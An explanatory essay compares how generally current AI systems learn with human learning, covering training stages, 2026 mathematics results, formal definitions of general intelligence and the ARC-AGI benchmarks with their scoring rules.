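# How general is learning in current AI systems? Planning, transfer and self-directed study compared with humans

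## How current AI systems learn, and the three-part example

Large language models are computer programs that have learned to continue text and can now also write software, interpret images and operate other programs. The best-known are ChatGPT and Claude. The most capable models at a given date are called frontier models, and in late 2026 these solve problems that take professional mathematicians days. It is a separate question how general their learning is, meaning roughly how wide a range of new skills they can pick up and how little they need to learn them. People keep learning all their lives, in whatever field comes up, whereas an AI system does most of its learning before anyone uses it. It retains what it learns afterwards in a different way and mostly for a short time.

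### Learning before release

A language model is a neural network, which amounts to a very long series of multiplications and additions. It turns a list of numbers that encodes the text so far into another list that gives a probability for every possible next piece of text. The numbers it multiplies by are called *weights*, and large models have hundreds of billions of them. Training starts with random weights and improves them in small steps, so no engineer chooses their values.

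Most of this learning happens in *pretraining*. The developer gathers very large amounts of text and other data, cuts the text into short pieces called tokens, and has the network predict each token from the ones before it. If the network gave probability p to the actual next token, its error is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. An algorithm then uses calculus to work out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would reduce the error, and adjusts the weight accordingly. After trillions of tokens, the network predicts well. It also gains considerable skill at tasks nobody set it, because the next line of a worked solution, for example, is hard to predict without doing the working.

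In *post-training*, the next stage, the developer trains the same weights further on examples of good answers and on rewards. For the reward part, the model makes many attempts at a problem, a grader scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. The grader can be a person, a second model or an ordinary program. Mathematics and programming suit this method unusually well because a program can compare an answer with the known one, or run the code and check whether it works. It is much harder to score automatically whether somebody bought the right food for a family of four, especially a million times.

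After a model is released, its weights normally stay fixed. Everyone uses the same weights, and conversations don't change them. If someone tells the model about their family's allergies on Tuesday, the weights won't contain that information on Wednesday. The developer may decide to train a successor some months later, perhaps partly on records of such conversations.

### Learning after release

The model can still use what the person told it while the words remain in its *context window*, the text and images it can take into account at one time. The network computes each new token from everything in that window. A good model given a few dozen sentences of an invented language with their translations may well translate a sentence it has never seen. Researchers call this *in-context learning*, which means doing a task better because of what is in the context window, with the weights unchanged.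 It is quick, and a handful of examples can be enough, but what the model learns this way is lost when the session ends.

An *agent* is a model that acts over many steps through tools such as a browser, a code runner or a robot body. The model only produces output, so software called a *harness* carries out the actions it specifies, puts the results back into the context window, and stores notes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a modest harness for a mathematics test. The model gets one tool for running Python code, with a fixed list of mathematical libraries and a limit of 30 seconds per run, and another for submitting its answer. Harnesses can be far more elaborate. In August 2026 Anthropic set its model Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Scientific American's *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math* recounts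 that Claude went through 650 ideas that failed and delegated the vetting to 60 other copies of itself, while the staff contributed little beyond encouragement. The run did not settle the hypothesis, but it produced a lesser result as a by-product, which Anthropic reports was then examined by two of its own mathematicians.

Long jobs produce more text than a context window holds, so a harness typically condenses the older material or saves notes to files. A system can therefore hold what it has learned in its weights, its context window or a file. Learning stored in the weights is available in every conversation and lasts until the developer trains a new version. Learning in the context window lasts until the session ends or the harness clears it. A file lasts as long as somebody keeps it, which may be years, but it has no effect until the harness or the model finds it and loads it into the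 context window, and its effect then depends on how good the note is. People keep notes too, but experience also changes their brains, so a person who shops on Monday shops with a slightly different brain on Tuesday.

### The three-part example

Three abilities illustrate what people mean when they call human learning general. A person can plan a grocery trip and carry it out. A month later, they can do the same in a foreign country, with unfamiliar shops, another currency and labels in another language. They can also learn calculus from a textbook without a teacher. Many people would say that no AI system can do all three.

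| Part | What it tests | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a grocery trip and making it | Planning and execution | The right food is in the kitchen, within the budget and on time |
| Doing the same in a second country a month later | Transfer: the effect of having learned one task on performance in another | The earlier trip makes the new one quicker or less prone to error |
| Learning calculus from a book | Self-directed learning: choosing what to study, how to practise, how to check oneself and when to stop | The learner solves problems it had not met while studying, and could not have solved before |

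The claim is about a single learner, so three specialised systems that are each good at one part would not refute it. It is also ambiguous, because "can do" may refer to a performance or to the learning behind it. A model that writes a flawless shopping plan for Lisbon may have transferred nothing from an earlier trip in Leeds if its pretraining data covered both cities. The month's gap matters because it is longer than an ordinary session, so anything the system kept from the first trip must by then be in a file or in the weights.

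### What a high score in mathematics can settle

The ambiguity causes the most trouble in mathematics, because AI systems now perform so well there. FrontierMath is a collection of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress. According to Epoch AI, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours. The hardest problems are in Tier 4, where the best score was about 5% when the tier came out in July 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro then raised the record to 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and its successor GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026 with 97.6%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post; OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the score up to 98%.

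The first and last scores are not strictly comparable, because in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected twelve of the original fifty Tier 4 problems and dropped seven more. Models get no credit for a correct answer when the answer key is wrong, so the early scores may have been too low, but not by enough to explain the rise. A model that scored 5 per cent solved two or three of the 48 problems then in use. Even with credit for all nineteen corrected or dropped problems, it would have scored under half.

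Contamination, the presence of test material or close copies of it in a model's training data, is a more serious worry, because OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has had access to many of the problems. In Epoch AI's comparison of Tier 4 problems, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 that OpenAI had seen and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had held back. Leaked answers would produce the opposite pattern, though with so few problems the gap may be chance. GPT-5.4 Pro also solved a problem that no earlier model had solved, and it seems to have done so by finding a 2011 preprint that shortened the work, according to Epoch AI's analysis, quoted in longform.social's *GPT 5.4 solves previously unsolved math problem* (2026). The test permits web searches, so the score reflects the model and its harness together.

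A high score on problems with known answers is also weak evidence of ability on problems without them. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) assembled 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026, and gave five AI systems a budget of $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%).

AI systems did much more than that in 2026, with larger efforts behind them and often with a mathematician using them. An OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim in algebra, and several independent mathematicians have since confirmed the result, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns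 the equations of fluid flow, in September, and released about 700 further results on a single day in October.

Then, on 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, explains it in plain terms: the prime numbers look random but never stray too far from the pattern one expects of them on average. The exact statement is about the zeta function, which is the sum ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … for s greater than 1, and which mathematicians extend to every complex number except 1. The hypothesis is that if ζ(s) = 0, then s is either a negative even integer or has real part 1/2.

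Alpöge published the proof as code rather than as an ordinary article. He released 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets software check every step of a proof. A day later, the people who maintain Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then, dozens of volunteers had compiled the code, and several checking programs by different developers had accepted the proof. Two independent tools had also confirmed that its final theorem is the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib already defined it, not an easier statement under the same name. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found in his own checks that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

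Hardly anyone can yet explain why the proof works. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that as of December no journal had published a complete account that a human could read. The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize for the problem. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) says the institute expects a rigorous human understanding to be hard to reach.

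According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach and steered towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, and Claude then supplied key steps that he admits he has not mastered. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) notes that the proof, unlike other recent results, seems to have required its human guide's expertise.

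These results refute the old objection that language models only repeat what they have read. No accepted proof of the Riemann hypothesis was in print for Claude to repeat. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page rival draft without AI and had shared his work with other mathematicians months before. But the draft was still unfinished when Alpöge made his announcement, and the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil made it known only hours afterwards, as Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports. The results still draw on human work. Quanta Magazine quotes the Fields medallist Tim Gowers as saying that the unit distance solution used some highly non-trivial mathematics by humans. Tristan Buckmaster worked with Alpöge and language models on equations of fluid flow, and his statement posted at NYU credits the basic idea of their programme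 to two human mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. It is unclear whether the Riemann proof contains new theory or a vast recombination of existing techniques, and James Maynard of Oxford says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that it is too early to tell. In both cases, the work started from the enormous amount of mathematics that Claude had already learned in training. Claude's weights did not change as it worked, so unless Anthropic trains a later model on what Claude worked out, it survives only in the Lean files and any saved notes.

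Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, takes the proof as a sign that intelligence is no longer what limits models. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) quotes him as saying that the remaining gaps are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". Understanding AI raises the opposite possibility, that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Wang's list is less reassuring than he makes it sound, because know-how and experimentation come from learning on the spot, and a person in a foreign supermarket lacks both.

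Frontier models can do calculus, and FrontierMath's problems in real analysis, the theory underneath calculus, go well beyond any first course. But pretraining gave the models more textbooks, lecture notes and worked exercises than any student could read, and in post-training the developer picked the problems, supplied the grader and decided when to stop. A person learning alone from a book has to make those choices. We can't tell from a model's exam mark whether it could make them too, and calculus is now a poor subject for testing this because every frontier model has already been trained on it. The test would need a subject of comparable difficulty that was missing from the training data, and the model would have to set its own exercises.

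## What it means for intelligence to be general

A frontier model may get the same mark in calculus as a student who has read a single textbook. Whether the two are equally intelligent depends on the definition. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, defined artificial intelligence in 1968 as making machines perform tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. José Hernández-Orallo, who studies how to evaluate AI, drew a different definition from the writings of another founder, John McCarthy, as making machines do tasks they have never seen and that nobody has prepared them for. Chollet (2019) observes in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that nearly every later definition contains one or both of these ideas. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine as general as a human, and arguments about AGI are often about which of the two ideas people mean.

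### Performance in every environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, offer a definition that makes no reference to human beings. They begin with an informal version, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To make this exact they treat the agent and its environment as taking turns. The environment produces an observation and a reward, the agent produces an action, and the cycle repeats. The agent's universal intelligence, written Υ, is then a sum:

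Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), taken over every μ in E

- π is the agent, meaning the rule that gives the probability of each action in view of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, meaning the rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in the environment μ.
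- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

Each extra bit needed to describe an environment halves its weight, so a 20-bit environment counts about a thousandth as much as a 10-bit one. Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people who see the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 to come next, although a fourth-degree polynomial that also fits gives 58. Under these weights, an agent that makes the simpler guess will do better on average.

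Under Legg and Hutter's measure, a very crude learner has higher universal intelligence than Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue would collect a great deal of reward in one environment, but that environment has a small weight because the rules of chess take many bits to write down. The crude learner keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times in ten it repeats whatever has brought the most reward, and otherwise it acts at random. It would lose every serious game of chess, but it would pick up some simple regularity almost everywhere else.

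Nobody can work out the sum exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter present it as a definition, not a test, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, say that turning it into a practical test is not straightforward. The weights are also open to dispute. Program lengths vary with the programming language, so changing the language can reverse the ranking of two agents, as Legg and Hutter admit. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their interest in decisions across many environments but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor. Without Occam's razor, there is no obvious reason to prefer these weights to others.

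Legg and Hutter don't know where people would rank on their scale. Much of the human brain processes information from the human senses, which doesn't help in most computable environments, so they suggest that a person might not score very highly compared with some learning algorithms.

### Efficiency in acquiring skills

Chollet, then a researcher at Google, rejects a single scale for every possible mind and judges intelligence by the tasks that matter to people. He also objects to measuring performance alone, because developers can achieve high performance without general intelligence, either by building in the solution, as the engineers of a chess program do, or by supplying unlimited practice. He imagines a table that pairs past situations with the right responses and returns the response for the closest match. With enough recorded play, it could master any given video game but would be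 useless at everything else.

He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over some range of tasks, which he calls its scope. Each task contributes roughly this amount:

skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The full formula averages this over the courses of training that bring the system up to the required skill, weighting each course by its probability. It then averages over the tasks in the scope, weighting each task by how much people value it. A system scores lower if it succeeds only occasionally.

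S is the shortest program that does the task well enough, and H(S) is its length, the same quantity as Legg and Hutter's K. H(S | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when given x as input.

- *Priors* are the share of the solution that the system starts with: [H(S) − H(S | initial system)] ÷ H(S). Knowledge that is irrelevant to the task hardly counts.
- *Experience* is the relevant new information that training makes available. At each step it is H(S | system) − H(S | system and new data), and the total over all steps is again divided by H(S).
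- *Generalization difficulty* is the share of the solution that is still missing when one has both the initial system and the shortest program that performs perfectly in training: H(S | initial system and training solution) ÷ H(S). Chollet's own wording describes the share that these explain, but his formula gives the share they leave unexplained, and his argument needs the latter.

Chollet illustrates generalization difficulty with a small example. A learner sees two points on a line, −0.75 labeled "false" and 0.15 labeled "true". The shortest rule that fits both is that positive numbers are true. This rule fails on the next point, −0.1, which is also labeled "true". A learner that had stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right, though its program would have been longer. To prepare for an uncertain future, a learner has to keep information that it didn't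 need to fit past data.

Chollet sorts systems by how far they generalize. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible continuation does not generalize at all, because it never meets a situation it hasn't accounted for. *Local generalization* means handling new examples of a familiar task, such as telling cats from dogs in unseen photographs. *Broad generalization* means handling a whole family of tasks, including situations the designers did not foresee. A household robot that could make coffee in any kitchen would have it. *Extreme generalization* means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, and in 2019 Chollet knew of no example outside biology. In the three-part example, finding milk after the usual shop has rearranged its shelves takes local generalization. Shopping anywhere in the world and dealing with whatever goes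 wrong on the way both take broad generalization. Someone who can do all that and also learn calculus from a book is approaching extreme generalization.

A situation can also be new to a system but not to its developer. Suppose a developer writes a rule for reading Portuguese food labels into a shopping robot that has never left Leeds. The robot can then read labels in Lisbon, which are new to it, because its developer had already solved the problem. Chollet uses *developer-aware generalization* to mean handling situations that neither the system nor its developer has encountered. He argues that people pass this stricter test too, since they handle situations that no human faced while the species was evolving. It is hard to establish that a language model passes, because developers can't easily say what is in trillions of tokens of training data.

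### Breadth of competence

In a 2021 article in *Scientific Reports*, Hernández-Orallo and several colleagues instead separated generality from *capability*, which is how much an agent can do in all. For example, two agents might each attempt a hundred tasks, divided evenly into ten grades of difficulty. One solves all fifty tasks in the five easier grades and none above them. The other solves five tasks in every grade. They are equally capable, but the first is more general because it solves everything up to its limit. On this view, an AI system that proves theorems but fails at an errand could be extremely capable without being very general. However, the result depends on how one grades difficulty, and a grading based on what people find hard may not suit a machine.

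*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) defines generality as the breadth of human cognitive functions that a system can reproduce. It scores the system 0, 0.5 or 1 in each of several domains and averages the scores. The domains come from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing which mental abilities tend to go together in people's test results.

The same theory underlies the best-known score of this kind. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten abilities, each weighted 10%, and tests AI systems on tasks adapted from psychological tests for people. A score of 100% would mean AGI. The paper scores two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

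| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

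Storage here means taking in new information from recent experience and keeping it. In the sample questions, the system has to name a person it met yesterday and recall a grocery list. Both models scored zero on every part. A long context window can hide the weakness for a while, but Hendrycks and colleagues regard this as a workaround that fails once a task requires days or weeks of accumulated material. They also don't accept looking things up in an external store as a substitute for memory, which is a strict standard because people write grocery lists down too.

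The weights give odd results when applied to the three-part example. Calculus is worth 2 points out of 100, and GPT-5 earned both. It also earned the 1 point for planning, where a sample task is to fit three European cities into fourteen days. Remembering anything from one trip to the next falls under storage, which is worth 10 points. The physical part of the trip is worth nothing because Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude motor skills.

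Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be generally intelligent at all, however well it scores elsewhere. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) addresses this problem by changing how scores are averaged. An arithmetic mean lets a strength make up for a weakness, but a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together before taking a root, falls to almost nothing if any score is zero. For long-term memory retrieval, GPT-5 scores 67 out of 100 for fluency and 0 for avoiding made-up facts, which gives an arithmetic mean of 33.5 and a geometric mean of 0.1. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system with 90% overall and zero for memory storage would suffer from a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores beside the total.

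The scores are also getting old. In August 2026, a year after GPT-5's release, the project's web page, also called *A Definition of AGI*, still listed the model's 57% score.

### Two learners with the same mark

Suppose two learners take up a branch of mathematics that is new to both, and both end up solving 90% of held-out problems. The quick learner needs 10 lessons and the slow learner needs 100, figures Chollet uses to explain his measure. The other numbers here are only for illustration. The shortest adequate solution takes 1,000 bits, and both learners start with 200 of them. Every lesson contains 80 relevant bits that the learner doesn't yet have. The quick learner absorbs all 80 each time, while the slow learner absorbs 8.

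Both have priors of 0.2. The quick learner's experience is 10 × 80 ÷ 1,000 = 0.8. The slow learner's is about 7.6, because Chollet counts the new information available in each lesson, whether or not the learner absorbs it. It would be 8, but the last few lessons contain less new information. If the generalization difficulty is 0.5 for both, the quick learner scores 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.45, and the slow learner scores 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 7.6) ≈ 0.06. By Chollet's measure, the quick learner is nearly eight times as intelligent on this task.

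Under Legg and Hutter's definition, the gap between the quick and slow learners depends on when the rewards come. If the only reward is for the final examination, they tie. Suppose instead that there are 1,000 lessons, each with a question worth 0.001, and that a learner gets nothing right until it has mastered the subject and 90% right from then on. The quick learner's expected total is 0.891 and the slow one's is 0.81, so needing ten times as much practice reduces the reward by only 9%. A learner that starts slowly can even earn more in the long run. In an example from Legg and Hutter, one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn and keeps using it, while another explores for 80 turns at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 every turn. After 100 turns the explorer has 36 against the other agent's 90, but it draws level at turn 640 and leads from then on. Legg and Hutter considered discounting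 later rewards, but decided instead to limit the total reward and let the environment determine when it comes.

The two learners get the same breadth score in the new subject because the examiner looks only at what they can do during the test. The quick learner would probably do better in some other parts of Hendrycks and colleagues' battery. One task requires working out an unstated rule for sorting cards from being told "right" or "wrong", but it is worth only one point. The learners would also score equally on Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' measures if they solved the same problems, because those measures depend on which tasks an agent solves and not on how much practice it had.

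### Learning or competence?

The claim that AI systems lack human generality usually rests on three disputed premises: generality is the ability to acquire skills rather than having many of them, people can acquire a wide range of skills, and current AI systems cannot.

Chollet begins his case for putting acquisition first with what we infer from human skill. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, and someone who learned chess could presumably have learned many other things. The inference fails for a machine that reached the same skill in another way. OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, had trained on 45,000 years' worth of play when it beat top human players. Chollet notes that ordinary players found reliable ways to beat it within days of its public release, and that it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

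Supporters of breadth can reply that Five was narrow by their standard too. Their serious candidates are systems that have learned almost everything people write down, and it is fair to ask why it matters how such a system acquired its skills. A family that wants dinner doesn't care how many shopping trips the robot needed in training. Chollet concedes that performance is the right measure when one only wants the task done. One could also limit the claim to problems that a person can solve on paper, where frontier models are strongest. Calculus would then count as evidence of generality, but the only part of a shopping trip that would count is the written plan.

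Breadth is a good standard as long as the list of tasks is fixed, but outside an examination the list changes. Shops close, a country introduces new labels, and a mathematician invents a field that was in nobody's training data. A system that has a thousand skills but cannot acquire another will slowly fall behind, and its developer will have to keep retraining it. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that checking whether a system can do everything requires an ever-growing set of tests, whereas a definition based on learning can be tested by measuring how quickly the system adapts to a new task.

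The two standards are less opposed than the argument suggests, because competence in old tasks can speed up the learning of new ones. Someone who knows Spanish learns Portuguese faster, and a model that has learned many programming languages may need only a short manual for a new one. Experiments are needed to measure how large this effect is. If it is large enough, a broad system will also learn efficiently on the tasks people care about, and the choice between the definitions will matter less in practice.

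### Are people general?

Goldfeder and colleagues also dispute that people are a model of generality. One of them, Yann LeCun, is a pioneer of neural networks and a prominent critic of the idea of AGI. They argue that evolution made people good at what survival required, and that people call themselves general because they can't see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest human chess player ever, but any decent program beats him, so they consider him bad at chess by an objective standard. Most people also can't find their way by echoes, as bats do. They propose replacing AGI as the goal with *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, which can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do and can also handle tasks that people can't.

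Chollet had also observed that people plan poorly beyond a few years and cannot multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads. They are good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a crude rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. Chollet compares the mind to the body, which evolved for running on the savanna and can also climb Everest or swim across a lake, but would not survive long on Venus. In his view, people are general only in a limited sense, though they can do far more than evolution prepared them for.

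Goldfeder and colleagues call that a contradiction in terms. They report an objection from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk, who say the specialization argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. On this view the brain is general in the same way as a computer, because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have finite time, memory and attention, and within those limits can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

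The answer rebuts the claim that people can learn everything, but the premise is only that they acquire skills over a wide range. Goldfeder and colleagues accept this premise, since they credit people with an incredible ability to adapt within the range of tasks they evolved to address. Most possible problems are also structureless puzzles that nobody will ever need to solve. The chess example is also weak because a program's victory over Carlsen shows that human skill has a lower ceiling, but not how much experience either player needed to become good.

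The February paper therefore weakens the case for the word "general" more than it weakens the comparison between people and machines. By making adaptability the goal, it even strengthens the view that learning matters more than accumulated skills. It also shows a real difference between the definitions. Human specialization lowers people's scores on Legg and Hutter's scale, because most computable environments are nothing like a supermarket. Chollet's definition treats a supermarket as a fair test because people care about supermarkets, and it doesn't penalize shoppers for being unable to navigate in four dimensions.

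### The claim that AGI has arrived

Some people in the industry say that artificial general intelligence (AGI) already exists. On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips used for AI, posted "AGI has arrived" about OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made the same claim that month. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reports that within hours the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to settle a scientific question by corporate fiat. Forrester, a consultancy, thought the post sounded more like marketing than measurement.

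Forrester also criticized Marcus, who co-wrote Hendrycks and colleagues' definition but in this dispute used ten requirements from a bet of his. Forrester thinks several of them look more like superintelligence than AGI. The complaint is fair, because nobody can meet a standard that rises whenever a model approaches it. But it doesn't support Huang's claim, because he named no standard. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition would have required a score of 100%, including full marks for storage. Under Chollet's definition, a list of Astra's achievements would not establish the claim without an account of what the model already knew and how much practice it had.

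The opposite claim, that current systems cannot acquire new skills, also needs recent evidence. Chollet judged in 2019 that neural networks were capable only of local generalization, but he was writing about far weaker systems than today's and allowed that later methods might do better. GPT-5 scored 7% for on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-4 scored zero, which suggests that they have. GPT-5 still scored zero for the card-sorting task and for storage, so the answer depends on whether acquiring a skill means learning it during a session or still having it a month later.

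Pretraining makes the comparison awkward, even with a definition as exact as Chollet's. If the learner is the released model, everything it gained in pretraining counts as priors, which the formula caps at 1 however many trillions of tokens were used. If the learner is the untrained network, the same tokens count as experience, which has no cap, so the model looks far less efficient even though its behaviour is the same. Calculus contributes little to the score in either case. A released model that already contains a full solution has a generalization difficulty of zero, so the task adds nothing. For an untrained network, the experience from pretraining far outweighs whatever a textbook might add. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by choosing tasks that neither people nor models know much about in advance and counting every attempt from the start, as Chollet tried to do with ARC,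 his collection of grid puzzles.

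## Learning an unfamiliar task from little experience

Testers can measure learning from little experience by giving every learner the same few examples and counting how many problems each one solves, or by setting a task and measuring how much practice each learner needs to master it. Chollet's ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1, and the harder ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, both provide a few examples per puzzle. ARC-AGI-3, released a year later, consists of small video games, and the score depends on how many moves the player makes. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs all three tests and holds yearly competitions.

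The tests rely as far as possible on *core knowledge*, the ideas that people are born with or pick up very early, such as that objects persist and that a closed line has an inside. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* points out that a puzzle in English would favour whoever had read more English.

### A puzzle with two examples

The puzzle below is in the style of those in ARC-AGI-1 but simpler than most of them. G stands for a green cell, Y for a yellow one and a dot for a black one.

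```
Example 1            Example 2                          Test
in       out         in               out               in
G G G    G G G       G G G . . . .    G G G . . . .     G G G G .
G . G    G Y G       G . G . G . G    G Y G . G . G     G . . G .
G G G    G G G       G G G . G . G    G G G . G . G     G G . G .
                     . . . . G G G    . . . . G G G     . G G G .
```

After the first example, at least four rules are possible: turn every black cell yellow, paint the middle of the grid, paint any black cell that has green to its left and right, or fill whatever the green cells enclose. The second example eliminates the first two rules, because most black cells stay black and the yellow cell is far from the middle. It also eliminates the third, because the cells inside the U-shaped figure have green on both sides but stay black. The last rule still fits, since the figure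 is open at the top and doesn't enclose those cells. In the test grid, this rule turns three cells yellow, and the learner has to get the whole grid right.

Puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 have up to 30 × 30 cells and ten colours. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games of that name, reports that people take about 30 seconds on average for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and five minutes for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, which may require them to apply several rules in sequence.

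Computers did much worse on the puzzles. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through huge numbers of programs built from hand-written steps. Language models did poorly until OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering. In 2024 competitors reached 53.5% with *test-time training*, in which a system makes small changes to its weights, which normally stay fixed after training, while it works on a new puzzle.

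The best competition entry for ARC-AGI-2 scored 24% in 2025. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen's entry scored 91.25% a year later and that three other teams passed 85%. Chen's system had no internet access during the test, according to the winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

Small or simple systems can evidently solve a fair number of these puzzles without first being trained on internet text. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a system with no neural network that searches for short programs that reproduce the examples. They report that it solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. Faisal mentions a network with 76 million weights, tiny by current standards, that scored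 35.69% on the public leaderboard after training from scratch.

### Games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-3, the player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, what the colours mean or how to win. Each game has several levels, and the only sign of success is that the next level begins. The player therefore has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it.

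The first level of an ARC-AGI-3 game is easy enough that a player can sometimes win it by luck, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. A player can also win a level with a mistaken idea of how the game works. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an agent that decided one game was about pushing boxes. It cleared the first level with that theory and was still relying on it when it failed the second.

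To set a human standard, the foundation paid members of the public to play the games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them completed every level on their first attempt. The common claim that humans solve 100% of the games means only that every game met this bar, and many testers failed games that others solved. On each level, the foundation ranked the people who finished by number of moves and used the move count of a player in the middle as the baseline. This baseline is demanding because it excludes people who gave up.

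The score for a level is

S = min(1.15, (h ÷ a)²)

where h is the number of moves in the human baseline and a is the number the AI system made. A level that the system doesn't finish scores zero. The printed formula in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper squares the ratio after capping it, which would allow a score of 132%, but the text gives the maximum as 115%. *Schema* (2026), which tests an agent on the public games, caps it after squaring, as here.

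Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. A game's score is the weighted average of its levels, but it can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The final result is the average over all games. Suppose a system clears three levels out of five, using as many moves as the baseline on the first, twice as many on the second and four times as many on the third. Its score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625) ÷ 15, or about 11%. Clearing just the first level of every five-level game at the human pace would give 6.7%.

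The test counts only moves in the game, so it measures how much experience a system uses but not how much computation. The system can reason for as long as its developer will pay for.

### From half a percent to the ceiling

No frontier model reached 1% at launch, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that ARC Prize later examined 160 runs by two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, and found three recurring kinds of reasoning error. Both models also scored below 1%. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* calls scandalous for a model so good at mathematics. Later that month, ARC Prize recorded 30.16% for Claude Opus 5.

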